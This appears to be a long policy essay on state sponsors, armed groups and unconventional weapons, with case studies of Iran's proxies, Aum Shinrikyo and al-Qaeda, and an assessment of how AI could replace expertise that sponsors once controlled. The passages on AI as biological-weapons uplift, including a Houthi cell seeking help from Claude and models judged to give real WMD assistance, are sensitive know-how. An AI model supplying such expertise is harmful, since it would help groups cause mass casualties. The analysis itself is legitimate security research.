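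The argument is weaker for chemical and biological weapons. Many more governments and laboratories have had access to dangerous chemicals and pathogens than to nuclear material, so the list of suspects would be longer. An outbreak may also look natural at first, and laboratory evidence may not settle its source, as with the 2001 anthrax letters. Retaliation might be milder too, since a victim would probably hesitate to destroy a government over an attack that killed dozens. Both p and C are therefore smaller, which makes a secret transfer look less reckless.

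Fear of being traced does not fully explain why sponsors held back. If it did, they should have been more willing to share chemical weapons than nuclear ones, yet Iran had chemical weapons for years and no confirmed transfer followed. This is probably partly because, as Byman points out, the groups were doing well enough without them. Sponsors also held back because they could not be sure what their clients would do.

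Deterrence depends on what leaders believe, and leaders make mistakes. Iran armed its allies partly to deter the United States and Israel from attacking it. Thomas Juneau, a specialist on Iran and Yemen at the University of Ottawa, told Daragahi that people had assumed "a mutual balance of terror", but the attacks still came. A government that misjudged its enemies that badly might also misjudge its chances of being caught. Victims misjudge as well, as the United States did over Iraq. A government that expects to be attacked whatever it does has less reason to hold back.

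Some critics worry about the opposite mistake, in which a victim who isn't sure of the culprit does nothing. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*, Lieber and Press answer with a hypothetical case in which Hizballah sets off a nuclear bomb in Israel. They doubt that Israel's leaders would spare Tehran because of uncertainty about where the bomb came from. Their argument is hard to dispute for two enemies who know each other so well, but it would be less convincing if the attackers were an obscure group with a weapon that dozens of countries could have made.

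Deterrence may also fail when a government has little left to lose. Iran in 2026, with its supreme leader dead and its ports under blockade, is closer to that position than most sponsors have been. It has kept supporting its allies, and there is no public evidence that it has given them unconventional weapons. But it had no known nuclear weapon to give them, and it was still negotiating, so it did have something to lose.

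### Why a sponsor cannot fully control its client

Economists call a relationship like that between a sponsor and an armed group a principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent who has its own aims and whose conduct the principal can't fully observe. A homeowner who hires a builder has the same problem. The homeowner can choose the builder carefully, visit the site and pay in stages, but has little power after paying in full.

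Armed groups are hard for sponsors to control because they have their own politics. Iran's allies hold seats in parliaments, run businesses and act on local grievances, as Daragahi found over years of reporting on them. Abdul-Zahra (2026) notes in *With Hezbollah battered, Iran’s emerging proxy network of Houthis and Iraqi militias* that some of the powerful militias Iran backs in Iraq sometimes act independently. A sponsor generally wants enough violence to hurt its enemy, but not so much that it gets bombed in return. The group may care much more about its own war than about its sponsor's safety.

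The more damage a group could do with one act of disobedience, the more its sponsor risks by arming it, from embarrassment if a militia misuses rifles to the destruction of the sponsor's country if it misuses a nuclear weapon. Leah asks why a state would give a group the power and prestige of nuclear weapons when it could control the group more easily by supplying limited conventional arms. A sponsor can cut off ammunition if the group disobeys, but it has no such hold over a group that already has a bomb.

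Sponsors manage the risk by rationing what they give. When Hizballah had three drones and needed an Iranian to fix them, Iran had a say in every flight, even if it never refused one. Supplying the Houthis with missile kits has a similar effect, because they need the next delivery to keep assembling missiles. The Century Foundation's researchers describe a "capability ladder" on which Iran and Hizballah train a group, then arm it, and eventually teach it to build its own weapons. Each step makes the group stronger and ties it more closely to Iran and its other allies.

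When an armed group lacks a weapon that its sponsor has, it is often unclear whether the sponsor withheld it. Iran and Russia have used the Shahed-136 attack drone heavily, but nobody has definitively proved that Hizballah, the Houthis or the Iraqi militias have used it. Iran may have withheld it. But the Century Foundation's researchers describe it as more complicated than the drones these groups do use, so the groups may have preferred those.

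Sponsors can influence the choice of targets by placing their own people among the fighters. In July 2026, American and Saudi airstrikes on militias in Iraq killed six Iranian advisers and at least 20 Iraqi fighters. The strikes followed a drone attack on Saudi oil facilities. Regional officials told the Associated Press that the Houthis had helped the Iraqis plan the attack. Officials and experts said Iran was using the Houthis and the Iraqi militias to make the war more damaging for America's Gulf partners.

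This doesn't prove that Iran gave the order. The Houthis have fought Saudi Arabia for years and had their own reasons to attack it, and a group that shares its sponsor's enemies will look obedient even if nobody is directing it. Outsiders can see the sponsor's control only when the sponsor wants something that the group does not, and they rarely learn of those disagreements.

### How clients escape

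An armed group escapes its sponsor's limits when it can get money, parts and skills elsewhere. The Houthis raise money from taxes, extortion, smuggling and the telephone companies they control. Their supplies now come from many sources, according to The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*. Armed groups once needed a powerful state or an arms dealer to obtain foreign technology, but many of the parts are now ordinary commercial goods they can buy in Asia.

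The skill to make weapons has spread as well. The UN panel noted in its 2025 report that the Houthis still knew how to make weapons after heavy American and Israeli bombing, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Panel of Experts Confirm Growing Houthi Threats in Yemen and Across Region*. According to Khabar News Agency (2026), a Yemeni outlet, the panel had concluded by November 2026 that intercepting finished weapons was no longer enough and that governments also had to restrict the commercial parts used in local production.

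The Century Foundation's researchers think a few groups eventually build up enough knowledge, networks and suppliers of their own to become very hard to uproot. Iran remains the strongest member of the alliance, but by this account it depends on its allies about as much as they depend on it. Some allies now train other groups. The Houthis have shared their military expertise with Iraqi militias and offered drone training to potential partners in Africa. The UN panel reported in 2024 that they had also agreed with al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, a former enemy, to transfer weapons. A limit that Iran sets for the Houthis may do little to restrain the people they go on to train.

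The Houthis are still far from independent of Iran. They cannot make all their own missiles and still need labelled kits with Iranian names on the parts. They seem to have gained the most independence in drones, but they still depend on Iran for their most advanced missiles, and Iran can stop sending them.

### What a group loses with its sponsor

A group that replaces its sponsor may lose capabilities such as advanced missiles, but it may also no longer need permission to use the weapons it has. Leah points out that a group that carried out a nuclear attack would lose its sponsors, since the victim would go after them. A group without a sponsor doesn't have to fear that loss, and the victim has no sponsoring government to threaten.

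Gabi Siboni and Simon Tsipsis (2025) argue in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies by Terrorist Organizations* that online tools already give groups independence from state sponsors and more freedom of action. Their evidence is thin and mostly concerns raising money. Money was probably never a sponsor's strongest source of control, because groups could often find it elsewhere. Sponsors had the most control when they alone could provide something, as when Hizballah needed Iran to repair its drones.

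AI could weaken a state's hold over the groups it arms where that hold depends on expertise. In 2005 Hizballah had to wait for Iran to send a technician to diagnose a fault. A model that can diagnose the same fault would remove one of Iran's chances to refuse, and a weapons cell in Houthi-held Yemen has already sought help from Claude. The company that runs a model can also refuse, but unlike Iran, it doesn't control the group's supply of missiles and has no capital city that the victim can threaten to bomb.

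The danger of a group using AI to do without its sponsor depends on the weapon. A group that wants a nuclear bomb would gain little, because it would still lack uranium or plutonium, which no model can provide. Biological weapons are more worrying, because materials are less of an obstacle and the most valuable thing a sponsor could provide is experienced people. Every sponsor so far appears to have refused to lend such people for biological weapons work. If AI could replace even part of their skill, those refusals would protect the public less.

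Some groups would remain cautious without a sponsor because they have much more to lose than a small group with no territory. The Houthis, for example, have ports, a capital and tax revenue that their enemies can target, although months of airstrikes did not stop them from firing on ships.

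## Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy group without a sponsor

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that made the nerve agent sarin in the 1990s and killed people with it in two attacks. It also worked on biological weapons for several years but is not known to have made anyone ill with them. No state armed or restrained it. Aum is the strongest available test of what a group can do on its own, because it already had much of what a sponsor might have provided.

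### What the cult had

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He later renamed himself Shoko Asahara and predicted the end of the world. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by the arms control scholar Philipp Bleek, puts the cult's membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. The cult controlled about two dozen properties in Japan, had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its senior members included a medical doctor and a man who had begun a doctorate in virology.

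The cult became violent gradually. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. A few months later members killed the dead man's best friend, who had tried to leave. They then killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes. That humiliation seems to have persuaded Asahara to try to cause the apocalypse he had been preparing his followers to survive.

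About a dozen members of Shoko Asahara's inner circle personally carried out the killings and later the attacks. By then they were too implicated in the group's crimes to leave easily. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what the facilities were for.

The police did little. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) quotes the columnist David Ignatius, who wrote that officers had evidence of chemical weapons production but could not prosecute because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. In 1993 people living near one of the cult's buildings complained of a foul smell. Officers visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack in 1995.

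Japanese officials' inaction gave the cult something close to a safe haven in a rich democracy. Japan still wasn't a passive sponsor in Byman's sense, because nothing suggests that its officials knowingly tolerated preparations for mass murder.

### The attacks

Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. In 2011, Ignatius put the toll of the Tokyo attack at 13 dead and 6,252 injured. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) gives 20 dead for the two attacks together. The toll rose in 2020, when a woman who had been bedridden since the Tokyo attack died.

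Whether the Tokyo attack was mass harm depends on what one counts. It killed far fewer people than the Orlando gunman, but it injured more than almost any attack with guns or ordinary explosives. It would probably meet California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Bergen takes the stricter view that even a group with scientists and money failed to build a true weapon of mass destruction. He thinks officials who knew this history might have been more sceptical after 2001 about al-Qaeda's chances of a large-scale attack.

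Aum made and used a nerve agent without a state's help, which disproves one version of the claim that sponsorship is necessary. Its record does not show whether a group without a sponsor could kill hundreds or thousands of people with such an agent.

The biological attacks failed. In 1990 members drove trucks to two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building and the Imperial Palace, releasing what they hoped was a deadly toxin. Nobody fell ill and the authorities didn't notice. The cult tried again in 1993, with anthrax and then with the toxin, and failed again. According to Bleek, Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

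### Shopping in Russia

Aum's dealings in Russia raise the possibility that it had a sponsor. It bought assault rifles, machinery to copy them, and a surplus military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. Some of this presumably came from state stocks.

Aum paid for its surplus arms, and the sellers had no obvious interest in an apocalypse in Japan, so the sales did not make them sponsors. Bleek lists no chemical or biological purchases and no specialists lent to the cult. His list may be incomplete, because any official who had sold Aum something worse would have had good reason to hide it. On the public evidence, though, Aum was an independent group buying in a country where a great deal was for sale.

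Aum was also bad at buying, which Bleek describes as marked by short attention spans and little regard for technical difficulty. The cult's other projects were similar. Members visited the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla in Serbia to read about machines that cause earthquakes, and the cult bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium.

### Asking the people who did it

Most of what outsiders know about the inside of these programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, first released in July 2011. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the team, which interviewed former members, including prisoners on death row, over about three years. The second edition added new material from insiders.

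Apparently nobody had questioned these people in detail about the biological programme before. Japanese investigators cared more about the chemical programme because it had killed people. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, says it is unclear whether any outside researcher had asked for access.

The interviews are imperfect evidence because the prisoners were recalling events from well over a decade earlier, and a prisoner facing execution may want to look less guilty or more competent than he was. Danzig and his colleagues warn that their account has gaps even with hindsight, and that assessing the cult at the time would have been much harder. Researchers can no longer question the main witnesses, because Japan executed Asahara and 12 followers in 2018.

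The main finding was that the cult's biological programme failed completely, while its chemical programme was "even more capable than would have been evident" from the Tokyo attack, in the words of the summary that Wittes reprinted. Danzig and his colleagues drew a general lesson from this about the two kinds of weapon, but a single cult is weak evidence for one. The contrast is more useful for working out what went wrong inside Aum, because both programmes had the same leader, the same funds and the same police to avoid.

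### How the cult ran its programmes

The cult put Seiichi Endo in charge of its biological work because his education was the closest to suitable. He had studied veterinary medicine and begun, but not finished, a doctorate in virology. The programme mostly involved bacteria, though, and he was not a bacteriologist. According to CNAS's coverage of the report's launch, Danzig said such work takes "a hands-on feel". Any such tacit knowledge Endo had came from a different field.

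Endo could not easily bring in anyone better. The leaders did the key work themselves, even driving the trucks, which helped keep it secret but limited them to their own skills. A few of the group's roughly 10,000 members were probably better qualified for particular jobs than the people doing them, but asking around for them would have meant explaining why. Any group planning mass murder has to choose between secrecy and skill, and Danzig and colleagues expect others to struggle with that choice too.

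Hierarchy helped at the start because Asahara could order and fund a weapons programme, and his senior followers persuaded, isolated or killed anyone who objected. But his power also meant that people with poor judgement controlled the money. Leaders ran pet projects and exaggerated their progress to please him. In 1990 the cult went ahead with its attacks even though its own tests had shown no effect.

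Asahara was also impatient. When buying a piece of equipment would have meant waiting about two months, he told his followers to build one themselves, according to Marshall and Juelich (War on the Rocks, 2026; summarised in Russian by Vladimir Ovchinsky in Zavtra). His personal doctor, Tomomasa Nakagawa, later recalled that their version broke down repeatedly. Marshall and Juelich also report that Endo gave important tasks to people with no biological training.

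The cult was unusually tolerant of failure and kept working through repeated accidents. One member fell into a vat of what was meant to be a lethal toxin, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning afterwards. Aum continued its work without investigating why.

Aum's fear of the police disrupted its weapons programmes more than the police did. In the autumn of 1990 officers arrested three of its leaders for fraud over a land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They did not revive the biological programme until 1992, so the fraud inquiry seems to have delayed it by more than a year. Danzig told the launch audience that paranoia was "an important disruptive factor" in such programmes.

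This qualifies the idea that Japan was a safe haven. The police rarely interfered, but Asahara and Aum's other leaders could not be sure that this would continue. A government that shelters a group can give its leaders that assurance, which allows them to plan several years ahead.

### The dispute over Aum's failure

People who think the danger of bioterrorism is exaggerated often cite Aum. An early example is Rosenau's *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001). Rosenau noted that the group had impressive resources, dedicated people and a strong wish to kill, yet could not make a biological weapon that caused mass casualties. He concluded that such an attack might be far harder than many people claimed. Marshall and Juelich report that police and security specialists repeatedly made much the same argument to them, asking who could do it if Aum couldn't.

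Rosenau also thought cults might be the groups least suited to this kind of work, because a "paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent atmosphere" is bad for scientific judgement. This undercuts his own argument, since if so, a cult's failure is weaker evidence of how a calmer group would do.

Marshall and Juelich accept that Aum met real scientific obstacles, but they object to the claim that it failed despite having biologists. They argue that a group can have some expertise and still lack what it needs. Endo knew some biology, but probably not the biology he needed. Such a programme also draws on several other disciplines, including engineering and statistics, and one person is unlikely to know them all. Aum also made poor use of the knowledge it had because of its secrecy, its hierarchy and the rivalry among its leaders. They conclude that policymakers can no longer treat the past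 failures of well-supplied groups as evidence that future groups will fail.

Poor organisation can't by itself explain why Aum's biological work failed, because the chemical programme had the same impatient leader, secrecy and fear of raids and still produced a weapon that killed people. Either the people assigned to the biological work or the difficulty of the task must have mattered too. The cult's chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had graduate training in chemistry, which suited his job much better than Endo's training suited his. That fits Marshall and Juelich's point about expertise. But the chemical programme's greater success fits Rosenau's view equally well, since the biological work may just have been harder for a group like Aum. Aum's case alone isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

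The Soviet Union had thousands of trained specialists and still found the work slow, which gives Rosenau some support, although the Soviet programme was trying to meet military standards that a cult could ignore. Fear and secrecy hampered both the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, which makes Aum's mismanagement look less peculiar. Its pursuit of earthquake machines was unusual, but most of its other faults seem to be common where people do secret work for a leader they fear. A future group may well avoid some of these faults, but it would be rash to expect it to avoid them all.

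Bleek takes a position between the two. He thinks the cult's struggles owed about as much to its own bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the work, and that later groups might be less inept. But he also calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that several obstacles were each enough to stop the programme. Correcting one mistake would probably not have made it succeed, which is reassuring about small improvements but less so about a source of advice that could help with many mistakes at once.

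Aum's record shows that money, buildings and science degrees are not enough. It is limited evidence about what a group with the right specialists could do, because Aum lacked them for its biological work. Rosenau's inference was reasonable in 2001, when a group without specialists had to recruit them. That inference depends on expertise staying scarce, so it weakens as AI makes some of that expertise easier to get.

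### Which failures advice from AI could affect

Marshall and Juelich think AI could help a group overcome both the technical and organisational obstacles that defeated Aum. They point out that leading models now outperform human experts on tests of rare biological knowledge and of troubleshooting laboratory protocols. They also rely on Juelich's interviews with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. Their organisational claim needs more care than their technical one, because ignorance caused only some of Aum's failures and Asahara himself caused others.

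A model would probably have made the most difference by filling the gap between Endo's training and his job. His scientific education would have let him ask sensible questions about a neighbouring field and understand many of the answers. He would still have had to do the work by hand. Trials with novices suggest that good answers don't automatically lead to good laboratory work, but those results may apply less to Endo, who was not a novice.

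A model would also have eased the choice between secrecy and skill, since Aum's leaders could have consulted it without letting another person into the plot. Secrecy greatly limited the expertise they could draw on, and it would limit a group with such a model less today.

It is much harder to see how a model could have fixed the hierarchy. Asahara could have asked it whether a project was going well, and it would have had no position in the cult to protect. But its answer would have relied on what he told it, and he knew only what his subordinates told him, which was exaggerated. Endo might have received an accurate diagnosis from the model in private and still found it too dangerous to pass on.

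Better advice would not have made Asahara patient either. A leader who won't wait two months for equipment can ignore a model's advice to wait, just as he could ignore an engineer's. Faster answers might even have encouraged Asahara to set shorter deadlines.

Given Aum's taste for fantasy, AI could have either hindered or helped it. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) uses the term "false affordance" for help that a tool appears to offer but does not give, because the user misunderstands the tool or because it doesn't work. The Aum members who travelled to Serbia to research earthquake machines would have been prone to this mistake. A model might have encouraged them with plausible nonsense. It might also have told them that the machines were imaginary, which would have freed their time and money for real weapons. The paper finds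 limited evidence so far that generative AI changes the nature of terrorism, but it covers ordinary terrorist activities such as propaganda and attack planning, so its finding may not apply to a group as unusual as Aum.

The cult's persistence is the most worrying trait to combine with AI. Danzig and colleagues advise treating a group's failures as a warning, because Aum's failures came before or alongside its successes. Aum kept trying but was slow to learn from its mistakes. An equally persistent group that used AI to interpret its failures might need fewer attempts, if its members reported those failures honestly.

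Aum would also have needed time, and a state's help with this would have been difficult to replace. Aum lacked people with the right experience for its biological work and had no assurance that the police would stay away. A state sponsor could have provided both, though no state is known to have lent a group such people for this purpose, and few governments would want to shelter a cult that hoped to end the world. AI could have supplied part of the expertise, and it might have let fewer people do the work, reducing the risk of a leak. But it could not have hidden the buildings or the smell, or stopped detectives from investigating a land deal.

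## Al-Qaeda, a group with a host state but no weapons supplier

From 1996 until late 2001, al-Qaeda's leaders lived in Afghanistan under the protection of the Taliban, an Islamist movement that ruled most of the country but had no advanced weapons or weapons scientists to lend. Unlike Aum Shinrikyo's leaders, they could be sure that the police would stay away. Al-Qaeda used the time to pursue chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and its results are the best available evidence of how much refuge alone helps a group acquire such weapons.

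### What the Taliban gave

Sudan sheltered Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, in the early 1990s but came under UN sanctions in April 1996, after refusing to hand over suspects in an attempt to kill Egypt's president (9/11 Commission, 2004). Bin Laden left the next month. Pressure on a host can work, but here it drove him to a host that cared less about it. Pakistan probably helped him make the move. Its intelligence officers reportedly introduced him to Taliban leaders, apparently hoping that his camps would train fighters for Kashmir.

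Al-Qaeda's members crossed Afghanistan's border without visas, imported weapons, drove vehicles with defence ministry number plates and moved cash on the state airline. American intelligence estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 fighters trained in camps that bin Laden supported. Only a few hundred of them seem to have become members, so al-Qaeda could be selective about whom it admitted.

The Taliban set few limits on bin Laden. He promised them he would be discreet, then gave CNN an inflammatory interview in March 1997. The Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, moved him to Kandahar, probably to keep a closer eye on him, but later stood by him when other Taliban leaders objected. Bin Laden also brought the Taliban money, which gave them a reason to keep him.

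Al-Qaeda did get some weapons training from a state. In the early 1990s it reached an informal agreement with Iran, and its members learned about explosives there and in Lebanon, where some trained in Hizballah's camps. Bin Laden was particularly interested in truck bombs, which al-Qaeda used against two American embassies in 1998. There is no public evidence that this training covered unconventional weapons. *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (Bain and Cirincione, 2006) cites the biological weapons specialist Milton Leitenberg's finding that no state was known to have helped any terrorist group obtain biological weapons.

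Al-Qaeda had refuge in Afghanistan but no weapons from a state when it killed nearly 3,000 people in the September 2001 attacks. *What to Do?*, the strategy chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, argues that an operation of that size needs time and space to plan, to train and judge recruits, and to test whether the plan works. Afghanistan provided much of this, but the plotters also took advantage of lax security in Germany, and the hijackers trained further in the United States under their real names. The attacks show that a group can do mass harm without a state's weapons, though they leave open whether it needs a state's shelter.

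### What al-Qaeda planned, built and claimed

Bin Laden called acquiring unconventional weapons a religious duty, as the security consultant Sara Harmouch notes in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (The Washington Quarterly, 2025). His deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to the military commander Muhammad Atef in April 1999 that al-Qaeda had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make.

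Zawahiri and Atef started a programme the next month, code-named Yogurt, after studying Western biomedical books. Its budget was $2,000 to $4,000, according to a 2009 CTC Sentinel article by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna. Iraq had spent more than $80 million on its own biological programme.

Al-Qaeda also recruited a few people with relevant training. Rauf Ahmed was a Pakistani microbiologist, and Yazid Sufaat was a Malaysian army captain who had studied in the United States. Both worked on anthrax and reported to Zawahiri, but they were in separate networks whose members did not know of the other network. This helped protect the secret, but it also prevented two of the organisation's few trained people from helping each other.

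After the invasion, American forces and journalists searched the camps and houses that al-Qaeda had abandoned. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on intelligence failures, later compared the finds with what American agencies had believed before the invasion. Its 2005 *Case Study* of al-Qaeda in Afghanistan concluded that the agencies had been right about the group's limited ability to cause mass casualties but had underestimated its biological research. The research had run for two years at several sites, two of which had commercial equipment and specially trained staff.

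| | Sought or planned | Found or credibly reported | Claimed without proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Several agents, one of them a priority | Equipment for limited production, scientific articles, handwritten notes | Sufaat's account of successful anthrax work |
| Chemical | An agent for possible use against Americans | Small amounts of simple toxic agents, tests on animals | Bin Laden's statement in November 2001 that he had chemical weapons |
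| Nuclear | A bomb, or the material for one | Documents on openly available concepts, contacts with Pakistani scientists | Bin Laden's statement that he had nuclear weapons as a deterrent |

Sources disagree about what al-Qaeda obtained. Some reports said it had isolated cultures of its preferred biological agent, but the WMD Commission was unsure how reliable those reports were. Harmouch writes that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s and that a test found it genuine. That account comes from Jamal al-Fadl, a defector who had stolen about $110,000 from bin Laden and testified that he had only heard about the test. The 9/11 Commission treated the purchase as a failure. In 2002, American experts found no credible information that al-Qaeda had ever obtained fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear bomb needs.

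Bin Laden's boast about nuclear weapons was almost certainly false, but the CIA responded with an assessment that al-Qaeda might be able to develop a crude nuclear device. The WMD Commission later complained that the CIA had not explained what evidence it was relying on.

Peter Bergen once called al-Qaeda's anthrax programme "a big dud". The Washington Examiner's *Al Qaeda’s Anthrax Program Was A Threat Too* replied that this was completely wrong, and quoted an earlier book in which Bergen had described anthrax diagrams from a safe house in Kabul. The diagrams are evidence of intent, so they do little to settle whether the programme was a dud. The WMD Commission's findings suggest a real programme with some trained people and equipment, but nobody has publicly shown that it produced a usable weapon.

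### Bin Laden's talks with a nuclear scientist

Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood helped start Pakistan's uranium enrichment project and designed its Khushab reactor, which could make enough plutonium for two or three bombs a year. He also believed that sunspots had influenced the French Revolution and that genies made of fire might solve the energy crisis. Albright and Higgins (2002), in *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists*, give two accounts of why he left government in 1999. In one, he resigned because Pakistan seemed willing to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests; in the other, his superiors pushed him out because they were worried by his sympathy for militants and his wish to equip other Muslim countries with nuclear material. In 2000, he and a colleague, Abdul Majeed, founded a charity that worked in Afghanistan with the Taliban's approval.

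In August 2001 the two scientists reportedly spent two or three days with bin Laden and Zawahiri at a compound in Kabul. Bin Laden said he had, or could get, radioactive material from an Uzbek militant group. The scientists reportedly told him that nobody could make a nuclear weapon from it. Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel that Mahmood showed bin Laden a sketch of a bomb, but that a sketch is "a very long way" from a weapon. Bergen thinks al-Qaeda had very likely bought radioactive waste.

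The accounts conflict. The White House said Mahmood had explained what facilities a nuclear weapons programme needs. Mahmood said in March 2002 that he had not discussed nuclear weapons and had gone to ask for $3 million for development projects. His son said, in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Bin Laden sought Pakistani’s help to make nuclear weapons*, that bin Laden had asked for help with a bomb and that his father had refused, warning him that building one was "not child's play". Pakistan concluded that both scientists had broken their oath of secrecy, but it did not prosecute them, partly because a trial might have revealed nuclear secrets. Albright and Higgins think the evidence favours the view that Mahmood provided secrets or arranged for others to do so.

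Even if they are right, al-Qaeda got little it could use. Pakistani officials argued that a bomb would have taken dozens of people and millions of dollars. Albright and Higgins call a similar official defence weak because outside help had advanced other secret nuclear programmes, including those of Pakistan and Iraq. But those programmes had government engineers who could use the help. Al-Qaeda had advice from a reactor designer, but no comparable team and no fissile material.

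The talks do not make Pakistan a nuclear sponsor either. Mahmood reportedly told his interrogators that Pakistani intelligence had approved his charity work and his meetings with Mullah Omar, though he later denied this publicly. No public evidence shows that the government approved the nuclear discussions, and it detained him when the United States asked. He seems more like the former Soviet scientists whom Western governments paid to stay in their own countries, because a state had trained him but no longer controlled him.

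### What ended the work

The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, and Kabul fell five weeks later. Al-Qaeda lost its camps, its laboratories and many of its papers. Pakistan arrested Ahmed after investigators found his letters to Zawahiri, and Malaysia arrested Sufaat. Harmouch says Sufaat also tried to restart the work in Malaysia, using medical laboratories as cover, and planned to move it to Indonesia, but nothing seems to have come of it.

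The invasion deprived al-Qaeda of its location, people and secrecy almost at once, so nobody can say which loss mattered most. The program had also run for only two years, while the Soviet institute Vector, with far more help, spent five years just learning weapons work. Al-Qaeda's failure to finish by 2001 is therefore poor evidence about what it might have done by 2011 if left undisturbed.

Al-Qaeda's haven in Afghanistan had kept the programme well hidden. One official at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center told the WMD Commission that without a couple of key papers found in Afghanistan, his colleagues might still not have grasped its scale. "We just missed it because we did not have the data," he said. Militants who later attempted similar work in Europe had much less freedom to operate. Kamel Bourgass, who had links to al-Qaeda, attempted to make poison in Britain in 2003 but never used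 it.

A modern AI model could have explained the biomedical books that Zawahiri and Atef started from and answered some questions for Ahmed and Sufaat, who had no colleagues to ask, but it could not have kept American soldiers out of Kandahar. If AI shortened the work, however, a group would need refuge for less time, and a place it could hold only briefly might be enough.

### The mistake about Iraq

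Bin Laden looked for a state that would arm him. In late 1994 or early 1995 he met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Khartoum and reportedly asked for space for training camps and help buying weapons. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that Iraq responded. He made more tentative approaches to Iraq around 1997, when Saddam Hussein was mending relations with Saudi Arabia and apparently preferred to keep his distance. Iraq, under growing American pressure, became friendlier in 1998 and reportedly offered bin Laden a haven in 1999. Bin Laden declined, apparently because he thought he was better off in Afghanistan. The Commission saw no evidence that any of these contacts led to joint operations.

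The case for war in 2003 relied on the beliefs that Iraq had unconventional weapons and that it might give them to al-Qaeda. The official verdict, quoted by the Arms Control Association, was that the American intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about the weapons. The WMD Commission found that the agencies had believed what they told the president and had not distorted the evidence. Better intelligence on Iraq's arsenal would have corrected only the first belief. Even if Saddam had possessed the weapons, giving them to al-Qaeda would have required him to trust bin Laden, who had backed his Islamist opponents in Iraqi Kurdistan.

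Leitenberg thought loose language had encouraged this sort of error. He argued that once officials called every use of biological weapons "bioterrorism", it became easy to credit terrorists with what only states could do. The habit of associating advanced weapons with states made a handover from Iraq easier to imagine, but it could also lead officials to overlook a small programme in Afghanistan. In 2000 some American specialists in state programmes thought their counterterrorism colleagues were exaggerating al-Qaeda's potential, because Afghanistan lacked the resources and infrastructure for sophisticated weapons.

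The invasion was meant to prevent an alliance between Saddam's regime and al-Qaeda, but it then helped to create one. Bergen notes that some of Saddam's former officials joined forces with members of al-Qaeda, and the resulting group, al-Qaeda in Iraq, set off crude chlorine bombs.

### Has the danger returned?

Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda again has much of what it lost in 2001. In 2024 the UN reported up to eight new training camps in Afghanistan, and affiliates in Yemen, Somalia and the Sahel have gained ground as foreign troops have left. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, said in 2023 that American intelligence collection in Afghanistan had "definitely degraded". Harmouch also writes that laboratory tools have become cheaper and that AI can supply technical instructions. Sufaat left Malaysian custody in 2019.

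Her evidence that al-Qaeda has refuge is stronger than her evidence that it is developing weapons. She concedes that direct evidence of active chemical or biological weapons work "remains limited" and that nobody knows how much al-Qaeda is using the new technology. Much of her evidence for the group's intentions comes from its own books and newsletters. One author, a former deputy leader, claimed "significant strides" in nuclear research, which resembles what bin Laden said in November 2001. The new camps could hide a laboratory, as the old ones did, but camps mostly train gunmen. The Taliban also have a reason for caution that they lacked in the 1990s, since they lost power for 20 years because they sheltered al-Qaeda.

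Harmouch also explains al-Qaeda's past failure in two ways that are hard to reconcile. She first says that it had the ambition and technical capability but that relentless American pressure stopped it. Here she relies mainly on Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who gives much of the credit to the CIA. Later she says Sufaat's project had the same kind of capability gap as Aum's and had not produced a usable agent before the invasion. The second explanation fits the WMD Commission's findings better. If pressure was the main obstacle, governments should worry most about the loss of intelligence, but the spread of technology matters more if the obstacle was a lack of skill.

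Bergen attributes the failures to high technical barriers. In his account, a quarter-century of official alarm led to a disastrous war, while the terrorists made only crude weapons that killed few people. He still expects AI to lower the barriers, partly because militants are often well educated. He and a colleague studied 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university. Of those, more than half had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering.

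Those degrees are less alarming than they sound, because Ahmed and Sufaat were better qualified for biological work than most engineers and still did not finish it. Bergen's newer evidence is about AI. In August 2026 Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them harmful to people. Separately, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction and judged that a third gave real assistance. But the Stanford team already had a laboratory and the skill to use it, and Tech Against Terrorism assessed the models' answers, not what anyone could do with them. Bergen accepts that making new viruses is still highly complex and needs special facilities.

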